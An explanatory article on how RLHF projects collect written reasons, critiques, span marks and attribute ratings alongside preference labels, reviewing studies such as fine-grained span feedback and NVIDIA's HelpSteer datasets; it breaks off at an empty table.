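# Collecting written reasons and critiques alongside preference labels for AI training

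## What a preference label leaves out and how reasons can be recorded

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it for qualities they cannot specify exactly, including much of what makes a chatbot's answer useful or pleasant to read. Usually, a person sees two answers to the same question and picks one, which records very little of their judgment. Many projects also ask the person why, through a text box, marked passages, scores on named qualities or a written correction.

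### From two answers to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method, known as RLHF, into three steps. A developer first trains a language model that can respond to users' questions. People then compare its answers, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices. The reward model takes in a question and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now one of several training stages. It mostly shapes style and preferences that are hard to quantify, while newer methods train models on problems whose answers a program can check.

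A rater is anyone who compares answers, whether the project calls them an annotator, a labeler or a crowd worker. Raters follow the project's written instructions, called guidelines, and produce preference labels. A preference label records which of two or more outputs the rater prefers, and sometimes how strongly, such as "slightly better". As Lambert points out, the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

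### Why one choice fits many objections

The standard reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same question. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer doesn't change it. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices probable, by minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) averaged over all the labels, where r is an answer's score.

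That expression doesn't include the rater's reason. Suppose A is shorter than B, gets a date right that B gets wrong, and is more polite. The rater picks A. One reward model might give A an extra point for brevity, another for the date, and another for politeness. All three predict the choice with 73% probability, so the label gives no basis for choosing among them, though they would score the next pair of answers quite differently. *From Weights to Words* (2026), which describes learned preferences in plain language, calls binary preferences "informationally sparse". *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tries to fill in the reason afterwards. Its prompts show a language model the question and both answers, tell it which one "an arbitrary person" preferred, and have it guess from a list what that person probably liked.

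More labels help separate the qualities that raters respond to, but only if those qualities vary independently. If the next thousand pairs include short rude answers and long polite ones, the statistics will gradually separate brevity from politeness. But when the rude answers are nearly always long, no number of labels will show whether raters minded the rudeness or the length. A rare objection may also not come up often enough to be detected. This gradual separation is the best argument for collecting bare labels in bulk, and some projects rely on it by design. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) observes that many protocols underspecify the criteria, especially when the raters are experts, and leave the reward model to infer them from the choices. The same paper warns that experts also take shortcuts when they judge citations, and a reward model will learn a shortcut as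 readily as a standard.

Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response adds less than expected. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that the developers reduced the answers to a binary signal before training the reward model.

### One pair of answers, recorded five ways

In an invented example, a user writes that their sourdough starter smells of nail polish remover and asks whether it is ruined. Answer A reads: "No, it's just hungry. Feed it twice a day for a few days and the smell should go." Answer B reads: "Don't worry, this is a classic beginner's mistake! As anyone who bakes regularly knows, a starter is alive and needs food. Throw away half, feed the rest twice a day, and the smell will go in a few days. Maybe set a reminder so you don't forget again."

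The user never mentioned forgetting anything. The rater finds B condescending and picks A. The project scores answers on correctness, completeness and verbosity, but not on tone.

| Format | What the dataset would hold |
|---|---|
| Bare preference label | A slightly better than B |
| Attribute ratings (1–5) | Correctness: A 5, B 5. Completeness: A 3, B 5. Verbosity: A 1, B 3 |
| Span feedback | Marks on "As anyone who bakes regularly knows" and "so you don't forget again" in B, with "irrelevant" from a menu of reasons |
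| Rationale | "Both would fix it, but B talks down to me." |
| Language feedback | "Cut the remarks about beginners and forgetting. Keep the step about throwing half away." |

The bare label keeps the direction of the choice and a rough strength. It costs a click, and the objection is gone.

An attribute rating is a score on one named quality. These ratings separate judgments that a single choice mixes together, so the record now shows that both answers are correct and that B is more complete. But they are misleading about the rater's objection to B. Because B ties or wins on everything except length, anyone who studies the scores will conclude that the rater picked A because it was shorter. A tone scale, like the one in the sample task in *RLHF*, a documentation page from the large data vendor Scale AI, would have caught this case. But a low tone score would not distinguish a condescending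 answer from a cold or gushing one, and the next objection that nobody had thought to list would also be missed.

Span feedback marks particular passages of an output, usually with a reason attached. It records where the fault is, so a developer can train on the offending words and leave the rest of the answer alone. When raters pick the reason from a menu, its accuracy depends on the options offered. Here the rater had to settle for "irrelevant", which is true of the two phrases but does not describe what was wrong with them. Omissions are also hard to record, since there is no passage to mark.

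A rationale is the reason a rater gives for their own label, as text or as highlighted words. The text box for it, whether compulsory or optional, is called a justification field. In the sourdough case, the rationale states the objection and ties it to the choice, but it does not show which part of B the rater objected to. Other raters might describe the same objection as "patronising" or "smug", so someone has to sort the text before anyone can count it. *DesignPref* (2025), a study of professional designers comparing screen designs, split the written reasons into sentences, grouped similar sentences by computer and had GPT-5 name each group. Each step can blur a distinction that a rater meant to draw.

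Language feedback is free text that describes how an output should change. It is the most directly usable of the formats because a model can attempt the revision right away, and it doesn't need a second answer for comparison. But it often leaves out why the rater wanted the change. A rater who only found B long-winded could have written the same instruction about beginners and forgetting.

### Rationales and critiques

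A critique is a written account of what is right or wrong in an output, with or without a label. People confuse critiques with rationales because the same sentence can serve as both, but different facts would make it false in each role. "B talks down to me" is a false rationale if the rater actually chose A for its length, and a false critique if B is not condescending. If a rater rejects an answer for recommending that a sourdough starter be fed twice a day, in the mistaken belief that this kills it, the rationale is honest but the critique is wrong.

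Whether a developer needs rationales or critiques depends on the purpose. Rationales are evidence of what people care about. Accurate critiques are better for training a model to find faults, and it hardly matters whether those faults decided anyone's choice. Models also write critiques. A judge model, sometimes called a generative reward model, is a reward model that writes a critique before giving its verdict.

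### What is known about commercial practice

Fields for written justifications seem to be an ordinary part of commercial annotation work. Scale AI lists a written justification among its common annotations, along with the chosen answer and a rating of how strong the preference is. Projects can also add scores for each answer and a rewritten version. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a template from another vendor, require "in-depth text feedback" with every ranking. An early Anthropic interface that Lambert reproduces had room for notes. Vendor templates show what customers can order, but there seem to be no public figures on how many order written justifications or use them.

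Little is public about the methods, either. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it; the largest recent releases are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. Standard contracts with data vendors often forbid publication. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies on how much they disclose about their flagship models. The average score for data acquisition was 31%, with Google at 33%, Anthropic at 25% and OpenAI at 8%. These scores are only an indirect measure of openness about preference collection, because they also cover web crawling, licensing and synthetic data, and only one of the twelve questions is about the instructions a company gave to the people who produced its data. Still, outsiders have to learn about written reasons mainly from academic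 studies and a few released datasets, whose raters and pay may differ from those used for commercial models.

### From an objection to the dataset

A rejection reason is an objection that led a rater to reject an output, whether or not the rater wrote it down. It reaches a dataset as text only if the rater notices the fault, thinks it worth reporting, has room to write it and does so, and the text is then kept during data cleaning. This list of steps is a way to organise evidence, not a finding, and in practice the steps blur. For example, a rater who knows that there is no text box may never put the objection into words. The list also assumes that the objection existed before anyone asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that this is always so in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, citing sixty years of behavioural research in which people answer questions without holding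 an opinion, or construct one on the spot.

A preference label doesn't record what the rater noticed. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) estimated, word by word, where raters looked as they compared answers. In one example, a rater's gaze focused on the odd claim that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon", yet the rater chose the answer that contained it. Evidently, a rater can notice a strange phrase without objecting to it. Lambert lists prefix bias, the outsized effect of an answer's opening on the choice, among the known problems of preference data. The jibe about forgetting comes in the last sentence of B, so a rater might overlook it.

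Whether raters think a reason is worth reporting depends a lot on the guidelines. Mercor has raters rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order, and then explain the ranking by the same criteria, including any trade-offs between them. Condescension is not obviously covered by any of these, so a rater might file it under helpfulness, or treat it as a private irritation and leave it out. Similarly, Scale AI's documentation gives a sample justification in which one response "has an issue in Truthfulness", which is the name of one of the scales. Raters who follow such an example will mostly repeat their ratings in words.

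In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 raters each read two long research reports, made a forced choice and wrote one to three sentences on the dominant reason. That is enough space for one objection, so the second-strongest, which might matter more to another reader, goes unrecorded.

Writing a reason takes a minute or so, much longer than clicking a label. In *DesignPref*, thirteen designers spent about three hours each explaining choices they had already made. They were paid $15.55 an hour and produced 1,378 short rationales, at roughly 44 cents apiece. Busy raters can skip the reason field if it is optional. If it is compulsory, they can satisfice, a term from survey research for giving an answer that is just good enough to move on, such as "A is clearer."

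*Surviving data cleaning.* Teams often judge the quality of labels by agreement, which is how often raters give the same label beyond what chance would produce. The usual measure for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of items on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than luck. If two raters agree on 80% of pairs and each picks the left-hand answer half the time, p_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.6. If both pick the left-hand answer 80% of the time, p_e rises to 0.68, and the same 80% agreement yields a kappa of only about 0.38. For a sense of real values, *PALMs* (2026) reports an average of 0.66 between two people grading the quality of machine-written rationales, and calls this substantial.

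Low agreement may mean that raters were careless or that they wanted different things. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) objects to discarding all disagreement as error, because some of it reflects real differences in values. Ghafouri and colleagues worry that developers mistake noise for values, and they find that removing the most inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Both concerns can be right, but a filter that removes labels for disagreeing with the majority will also remove the label from the one rater who noticed that B was condescending.

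*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, shows how ordinary data cleaning can do this. Raters chose on a five-point scale and could add notes. The researchers removed 151 of 972 judgments for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks and other abnormal behaviour. Ten raters came back three days later and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 repeated comparisons. The "slightly better" judgments were not very consistent, so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. That is sensible for a test set, but it would also have removed the sourdough judgment and any note about being talked down to. Mild objections of that sort are probably mostly among the slight preferences. Any text that survives cleaning still has no effect on an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, which uses only the question, the two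 answers and the choice.

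## Marking good and bad passages: two studies of span feedback

A developer who wants raters' reasons to affect training has to change the training method as well as the rating form. Two studies did this with span feedback. One turned the raters' marks into penalties, and the other turned them into corrections.

### A reward model for each kind of error

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had T5-large, a small model by today's standards, write paragraph-length answers to factual questions from a set of Wikipedia passages. Fifteen crowd workers, picked from about 70 who took a qualifying test, highlighted the mistakes in some 3,350 of these answers and gave each highlight one of five labels: irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent, inconsistent with the passages, or impossible to verify from them. They also marked any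 sentences in the passages with information the answer should have included, then rewrote the answer to fix every problem they had found.

Before training, the researchers merged the five labels into two groups, based on whether a worker needed the passages to spot the mistake. Missing information formed a third group.

| Error type | Labels the workers used | Unit of text | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
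| Relevance | Irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent | Sub-sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 0.3 |
| Facts | Inconsistent, unverifiable | Sentence | 0.5 |
| Completeness | Missing answer, missing background | Whole answer | 0.3 |

The researchers chose these units because workers could agree on them. Two workers marking the same answer seldom highlighted exactly the same words, but they agreed 83% of the time on whether a sub-sentence contained a relevance error, 92% on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and 85% on whether an answer was complete. These raw percentages slightly overstate the workers' reliability because they include agreement by chance. Workers called 75% of answers incomplete, so two people guessing at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time. Against that baseline, 85% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.6.

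Each error type then got its own reward model. The relevance model gives a sub-sentence +1 if it predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one, and the facts model does the same for sentences. The completeness model gives the whole answer a single score. As the language model writes, each token (a word or part of a word) earns

reward(t) = Σ_k Σ_j [t ends unit j] × w_k × R_k(j) − β × log( P(t) / P_start(t) )

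where R_k(j) is the score that reward model k gives to unit j, and w_k is that model's weight. The bracket equals 1 at the last token of a unit and 0 elsewhere. The final term, common in RLHF, charges the language model for drifting away from the probabilities it started with.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an answer that begins "It takes longer for water to boil at high altitudes" and then explains that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence is false, so it gets 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for facts. The second gets 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for facts, and the answer as a whole gets another 0.3 for completeness. An ordinary reward model would have given the whole answer a single score, −0.35 in their illustration, which doesn't show that the second sentence was correct.

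For comparison, the same workers ranked answers in the ordinary way, and the researchers trained a second model on those preferences. Each task took about six minutes per question. In that time, a worker either marked one answer or ranked four, which gave six comparisons, so the ordinary reward model had 14,981 pairs to learn from. It still predicted the workers' choices only 57% of the time.

The workers then judged answers to 200 test questions. They found fewer errors of both relevance and fact in the answers from the model trained on marks. Its answers were more complete on 19.5% of questions, less complete on 9.5%, and tied on the rest. Overall, the workers rated its answers better on 30.5% of questions (61) and worse on 24.5% (49), but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time. Even a tie would reflect well on the marks, since the other model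 had trained on exactly this kind of overall judgment. Automatic scores were also higher for the model trained on marks, but they deserve little weight because they came from the reward models that the training had optimised against.

Some of the benefit of span feedback comes from the location alone. In a side experiment, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to be less toxic, using an existing toxicity detector and no new human feedback. Training reduced the toxicity measure from 0.192 to 0.130 when the detector scored the text once, at the end, and to 0.081 when it scored the text after every sentence.

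The labels also let a developer decide later how much each reason should count. When the researchers lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, average answer length rose from 75 to 110, and the answers became more complete and more factual but less focused. When they removed the relevance model, the language model copied long stretches of the passages. A developer can't make this kind of adjustment with a single preference score, because the rater's choice has already fixed the trade-off.

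The researchers discarded relevance marks on passages shorter than five words, reasoning that such passages carry little information or that the worker was being very careful or strict. This probably removed some fussy marks, but it would also have removed a valid objection to a single word, such as a sneering "obviously".

### From free comments to a list of reasons

Wu and colleagues gave their workers a short list. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) built a much longer one from raters' own words. They collected Yelp reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers, had GPT-4.1 write demanding questions about each document, and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, answer every question twice.

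Three pilot raters read 100 of the answers, highlighted what they liked and disliked, and explained each highlight in a phrase or a sentence. The researchers sorted these comments by thematic analysis, a method from psychology in which analysts label each comment, group the labels into themes and check the themes against the comments. This produced 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. The dislikes include factual errors, misrepresented sources, wordiness, an unsuitable tone, too many options at once, one-sidedness and "I just disagree with it". Each list ends with an "Other" box and space for a written answer.

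Four new raters then used the finished lists. They read two answers to a question, highlighted passages in both and ticked as many reasons as applied. They also answered similar questions about each answer as a whole, which let them record faults that couldn't be tied to a passage. Finally, they chose the better answer and wrote down why.

The 277 annotated answers contain 145 liked passages and 1,303 disliked ones, an average of about half a like and nearly five dislikes per answer. Raters ticked an average of 3.8 reasons per passage. It isn't clear why dislikes outnumber likes nine to one, since the guidelines asked for both and set no quota. The answers may have been weak, or faults may be easier to point out than merits.

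All this took 455 seconds for a pair of answers, against 419 seconds for a plain comparison, an increase of 9%. The increase is surprisingly small, because a typical pair drew about ten highlights and forty ticks, which nobody could make in 36 seconds. The marking must have replaced some of the time raters spend on a plain comparison, presumably rereading and making up their minds. CH-Wang and colleagues similarly explain that the questions were hard and the answers long, so raters had to reason about particular passages anyway. On short chatbot exchanges, where a comparison can take seconds, the same marking would probably increase the time by a much larger percentage.

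### Turning each objection into a training pair

CH-Wang and colleagues do without reward models. They hand the marked answer back to Llama, together with the rater's reasons and the source document, and ask for a series of revisions that each deal with one disliked passage. The condescending sourdough answer, with its two marked passages, might go through these versions:

- Version 0 is the original answer.
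- Version 1 drops "As anyone who bakes regularly knows" and leaves the rest alone.
- Version 2 also drops "so you don't forget again".

The method assumes that each version improves on the one before it, so the series yields two training pairs, with version 1 preferred to version 0 and version 2 preferred to version 1. The two versions in each pair differ mainly in what the rater objected to, unlike the answers in an ordinary comparison.

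Llama could edit text outside a marked passage when the sentence needed it. An automatic check rejected any series of edits in which one step changed several places, and Llama tried again. The main text describes the edits as running left to right, but the prompt in the appendix orders them by randomised numbers. The 277 answers produced 1,303 steps, one for each disliked passage.

The researchers trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and some of its variants. DPO adjusts the language model directly, without a reward model, to raise the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected text. Because nearly identical pairs share most of their text, lowering the probability of the rejected version can also lower that of the preferred one. Plain DPO on the step-by-step pairs could ruin the model, so the researchers used whichever variant did best on separate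 validation data.

To compare the trained models, four people made 263 judgments on answers to 40 new prompts, and an automated judge made 2,898 judgments on 138 prompts. The researchers converted the results to Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The table shows 95% intervals for the gap between each model's rating and the top model's.

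| Training data | Human Elo | Distance from top | Automated Elo | Distance from top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 | −314 to −223 |
| Imitating the fully revised answers | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 | −313 to −234 |
| Plain comparisons, 277 pairs | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 | −291 to −207 |
| First edit only, 277 pairs | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 | −232 to −147 |
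| Original against final version, 277 pairs | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 | −57 to +31 |
| Step-by-step edits, cut to 277 pairs | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 | −76 to +28 |
| Step-by-step edits, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | top | 1629 | top |

Step-by-step edits beat plain comparisons by 169 points among the human judges, equivalent to a 73% win rate. The interval is wide, from barely above 50% to about 81%. The automated judge gives a tighter estimate in the same direction, though its preferences may not be a reliable measure of quality.

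The number of pairs does not explain the result, because the model still scored 1620 when the step-by-step pairs were cut to the number the other methods had. The intermediate steps don't matter much either, since pairing the original answer with the final version did almost as well. A footnote attributes the rise from 1612 to 1634 to the extra 9% of rater time, but training the model that scored 1612 also required the marks. The proper baseline is the 1465 for plain comparisons, so the paper's case is stronger than its footnote suggests.

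CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that marking one passage per answer might be enough. That may well be true for training, but a project that did this would record about one in five objections.

The experiment doesn't show how much the raters' reasons contributed. No condition had Llama revise its answers without the marks, or with the marks but without the ticked reasons, and the paper lists both as future work. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (2024) gives some grounds for doubting that the reasons were needed, since it found that minimal edits can help even when no rater has given a reason for them. In that study, a language model made minimal edits to rejected answers, and training on the edits raised the win rate by up to 5.1 percentage points over ordinary RLHF.

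The other limits are simpler. Llama-3.1-8B is far weaker than current frontier models, which might gain more or less from revising their own answers. Four raters supplied all the marks. Every question was about a document, and the authors expect that advice, therapy, tutoring and code would each need a new list of reasons.

### Do raters who mark different passages disagree?

All four raters annotated the same 100 items. Their Fleiss' kappa (the version of kappa for more than two raters) was 0.47 for which answer was better, meaning any two of them chose differently roughly a quarter of the time. Agreement was negligible on which passages to mark and why.

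CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the raters were not actively disagreeing about the passages. Nobody had asked them to mark everything, so each may have left out points they would "endorse as reasonable if asked". A project can test this by showing raters one another's marks. CH-Wang and colleagues did not do this, but researchers in neighbouring fields have.

*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test. In it, professional translators marked errors in machine translations. When two translators marked the same text independently, their marks overlapped poorly, scoring 0.31 to 0.35 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers then gave translators a text that already carried someone else's marks, without saying whose, and let them change anything. The translators kept 62% of the marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 67% in English–German, adjusted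 about 12% in each, and deleted 25% and 21% respectively. They also added more than half as many new marks as they had been given.

This partly supports CH-Wang and colleagues. A second rater still accepted most of the marks they would not have made themselves. But people also tend to accept marks they are shown, even wrong ones. Riley and colleagues planted false marks on correct text, and the translators left 13% of them untouched in one language pair and 25% in the other. One translator kept 79%. If translators kept the real marks they disagreed with at the same rate, genuine endorsement falls to about 56% in both language pairs, plus the marks they adjusted.

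In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) ran a similar check on labels with written reasons. Four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a sentence explaining each label. Agreement on the labels was low, at 0.35 on a scale similar to kappa. At least a month later, the same people judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, with names removed. A majority of the other annotators accepted 83% of them. Here too, annotators who chose different labels mostly held compatible views. But 37.6% of the items had a label that its own author now rejected, so a fair amount of the variation was error. A single round of marks, like the one CH-Wang and colleagues collected, can't separate errors from legitimate differences. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same data to show that a second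 round also lets analysts estimate which items are hard and which annotators consistently differ.

It is normal for annotators to miss this much. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) had ten crowd workers mark errors in each paragraph, because their pilots had shown that any one worker would miss most of them. For repetition, the other nine workers between them had also marked 88% of the text that a given worker marked, but that worker had found only 35% of what the nine found. For violations of common sense, the other nine had marked only 17% of what a given worker marked. Some of the marks that nobody else made may be real errors that the others missed, and some are probably wrong or filed under another label.

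So omission accounts for much of the low overlap in translation and inference, and about a fifth of the marks are really in dispute. The disputed share is probably higher for likes and dislikes, because whether a tone is tiresome depends on the reader, unlike whether a translation is wrong. The choices between answers also suggest this, since raters disagreed about a quarter of the time even though everyone had to choose and omission could not be the cause.

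CH-Wang and colleagues build each series of revisions from one rater's marks and never take a vote, so the training data includes objections that only one person raised. The drawback is that it also includes contradictions. If one rater thinks a paragraph is too wordy and another thinks it lacks depth, both revisions count as improvements.

### What an unmarked passage means

Wu and colleagues treat unmarked text as correct. Sub-sentences without a relevance mark, a little over half of the total, go into training as "no error". The researchers made one exception: they left sentences with only a relevance mark out of the training data for the facts model. Their guidelines told workers not to check irrelevant passages for factual mistakes, so the lack of a factual mark on these sentences didn't mean that workers had found them accurate.

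Treating unmarked text as good is reasonable when raters have looked for every mistake, as the workers in this study were told to do. It makes less sense for the raters in CH-Wang's study, who were told to imagine directing someone's attention to what they liked or disliked. Even careful raters miss a lot. When translators in Riley's study reviewed their own marks, they added between 30% and 41% more. A reward model trained on the first pass would have learned to treat those errors as acceptable.

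CH-Wang and colleagues carry unmarked text over from one version to the next, largely unchanged. Because it appears on both sides of each pair, training should do little to make it more or less likely. This is the most cautious way to interpret unmarked text, because it counts the text as neither good nor bad. There may not have been much of it. CH-Wang and colleagues report that raters highlighted 115,000 words, or about 415 per answer, which is probably most of a typical answer, though overlapping marks would inflate the figure.

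Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, draw a much bolder conclusion from what people leave out. They start from an observation about conversation: someone who explains the choice of a mushroom by its colour and shape implies that its weight didn't matter. Their method turns that implication into extra training data:

1. A person chooses between two items and says which features mattered.
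2. The method assumes that every other feature was irrelevant to the choice.
3. It swaps the values of those features between the two items, in every combination, and keeps the person's choice as the label.

Suppose mushroom X scores 0 for poison and 1 for size, and mushroom Y scores 10 and 2. The person picks X and mentions only the poison. The method then swaps the two size scores to add a new pair, in which a mushroom with scores of 0 and 2 beats one with scores of 10 and 1. With six features and one mentioned, a single answer can yield 31 extra pairs.

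In simulations, the method reached an accurate reward model after fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning, especially when only one feature mattered. It also did better with real written descriptions of flight preferences, which GPT-4 converted into lists of relevant features. In a third test, 36 people in three groups of 12 answered questions about mushrooms. Describing the important features did not take statistically significantly longer than simply choosing, but with groups that small, only a large difference would be detectable.

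The study with people does not settle whether raters are indifferent to features they don't mention. The researchers gave participants a scoring rule and trained them to apply it, so they knew exactly which features counted and had no reason to forget one. A rater expressing their own tastes may have three objections and write down only the first that comes to mind.

The sourdough example shows where the inference would go wrong. The rater complained only of condescension and didn't mention that B was more complete. Swapping completeness does no harm, since the rater would presumably still pick A once it had that advantage too. But A was also shorter. If the rater liked that without saying so, making A the longer answer and B the shorter one might lead the rater to choose B. In general, swapping an unmentioned quality is safe if it favoured the rejected answer, but risky if it favoured the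 chosen one.

Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that a program can exchange the separate features of mushrooms but can't easily move the toxicity of one text into another without changing anything else.

### What a list built from three people's comments can miss

Ticked reasons are easier to count and train on than free text, but the 19 reasons for disliking a passage reflect what three people happened to object to in 100 answers from one model. If one person in ten holds a certain objection, the chance that none of three pilot raters holds it is 0.9³, or 73%. If three people in ten hold it, the chance is 34%. These figures understate the risk of missing an objection, because they assume that everyone who holds it sees an answer that prompts it and writes it down. Dou and colleagues refined their list of errors with 30 crowd workers and 750 annotations. By the same calculation, 30 people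 would have about a 4% chance of missing the one-in-ten objection.

The choice of pilot raters matters as much as their number. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), lay users' criteria emphasized clarity, format and tone more than technical correctness. A pilot with three lay readers would produce a different list of reasons than a pilot with three doctors, even if both groups read the same answers. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting template for AI judges, has developers state what their criteria miss and whose values the criteria embed. The same disclosures would suit any published list of reasons.

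Raters could like a passage for acknowledging uncertainty or for assessing how reliable the information is, but no box let them dislike one for sounding overconfident. They could tick "factually wrong", which is a different complaint, or the box for unsuitable tone, which also covers many other problems.

New models also bring new faults. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine software practitioners set criteria for a language model's output and then grade examples. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they had not expected. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one said. Participants also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two at first failed any list of names that contained something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was good enough if most entries were proper nouns. Raters can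 therefore change what they mean by a box even if its wording stays the same. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows* notes that the new criteria may be real discoveries or just reactions to the few outputs on the screen.

The "Other" box is the safeguard against all this. Anything a rater writes there can go into the rewriting prompt with the ticked reasons, so an unanticipated objection could shape a revision immediately. But to use the box, a rater has to notice that none of the 19 reasons quite fits and then type something, when a near fit is one click away. Survey researchers have long known that people offered a list tend to answer from it. A broad catch-all option strengthens that tendency. Dou and colleagues describe their "incoherent" label as a fall-back, and raters could easily come to use "It feels generic or incomplete" the same way.

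One alternative is to drop the list and have software locate the passages raters comment on. In *Text2Grad*, Wang, Wang and colleagues match each phrase of a free-text critique to the words it refers to, then turn the matches into rewards. Raters can then object in their own terms, although a wrong match would penalise the wrong words.

CH-Wang and colleagues count 5,520 ticks across all the reasons but do not report how many raters used "Other" or what they wrote there. A low number could mean that the list was complete or that raters had settled for the closest listed reason. Several similar comments would be more informative, because they would identify a twentieth reason.

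## Attribute ratings with a written justification: the HelpSteer datasets

In NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, raters score each answer on five fixed qualities, choose the better answer, and explain the choice in a justification field. Between the second release and the third, NVIDIA rewrote the instructions for that field, and the average justification shrank by more than half. Comparing the two releases therefore gives rough evidence of which reasons raters leave out when they have less room, although the releases also differ in other ways.

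### What the raters filled in

For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) hired about 1,000 raters through Scale AI to score pairs of answers on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three raters scored each pair, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness.

The raters also chose the better answer and wrote down why. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published these choices in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, four months after the scores. The scale runs from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), and it has no zero because the researchers wanted to stop raters from staying neutral. Raters could also mark "Neither response is valid" when both answers were too bad to compare.

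Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, kept this design and extended it to science, programming and 13 languages besides English.

| | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | 9,125 | 40,476 |
| Raters | About 1,000, all in the US | Over 6,400, from 77 countries and regions |
| Vendors | Scale AI | Scale AI; Translated for the multilingual part |
| Source of questions | Mostly ShareGPT, where people post their ChatGPT conversations | WildChat, a larger and newer collection, for general and science questions; ShareGPT for the rest |
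| Source of answers | Mostly NVIDIA's own models | 17 models, most from other companies |
| Rules for the justification | Few | 10 to 50 words, with a fixed opening |
| Average justification | 483 characters | 215 characters |

HelpSteer3's raters also had twelve checkboxes for particular faults, none of them for tone. Five were for correctness, including missing information and unwarranted refusals, and seven were for coherence, including repetition, awkward phrasing and replying in the wrong language. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA collected this data but did not release it.

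Under the new rules, raters had to write a justification of "typically 1-2 sentences / 10-50 words", without lists, vague statements or the first person. The first sentence had to restate the rater's preference and its strength in a fixed form, such as "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2". That sentence takes up 38 to 47 characters, about a fifth of the average justification, and adds no information beyond the label.

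NVIDIA had a practical reason for the set form. HelpSteer2's annotators had few rules to follow, and 7.6% of their justifications never stated an overall preference. Some listed the strengths and weaknesses of each answer, some compared the answers on a single quality, and some called them equal. The researchers discarded all of these, roughly 2,000 texts, because they contained no overall preference for a program to extract automatically. Many of the discarded texts must have contained good reasons.

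The ban on the first person affects what a rater can express. In the sourdough example, "B talks down to me" would have to become something like "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2. Both would fix the starter, but @Response 2 is condescending." The compulsory opening takes up eight of the 18 words. The rewording also makes the rationale read like a critique, which hides that the judgment depends on the reader.

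Raters also had to weigh the criteria in a fixed order:

1. overall helpfulness
2. correctness and completeness
3. coherence and clarity
4. length
5. complexity of language

Under NVIDIA's rules, length and complexity "should have no direct impact on preference ranking" in most cases, but raters were supposed to break ties by rating the shorter answer slightly better. A justification that praises an answer for being shorter may therefore reflect this rule rather than the rater's taste. HelpSteer2 had used a different order, with instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity.

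### Which reasons raters dropped

In the HelpSteer3-Preference paper, Wang and colleagues searched the justifications in both releases for words linked to each of the five qualities. For example, the helpfulness list includes "helpful", "useful" and "instruction", and the correctness list includes "accurate", "wrong" and "missing". The table gives the percentage of justifications with at least one word from each list. The last row gives the sum of these percentages, which is the average number of qualities per justification.

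| Quality | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 | General | Science | Code | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
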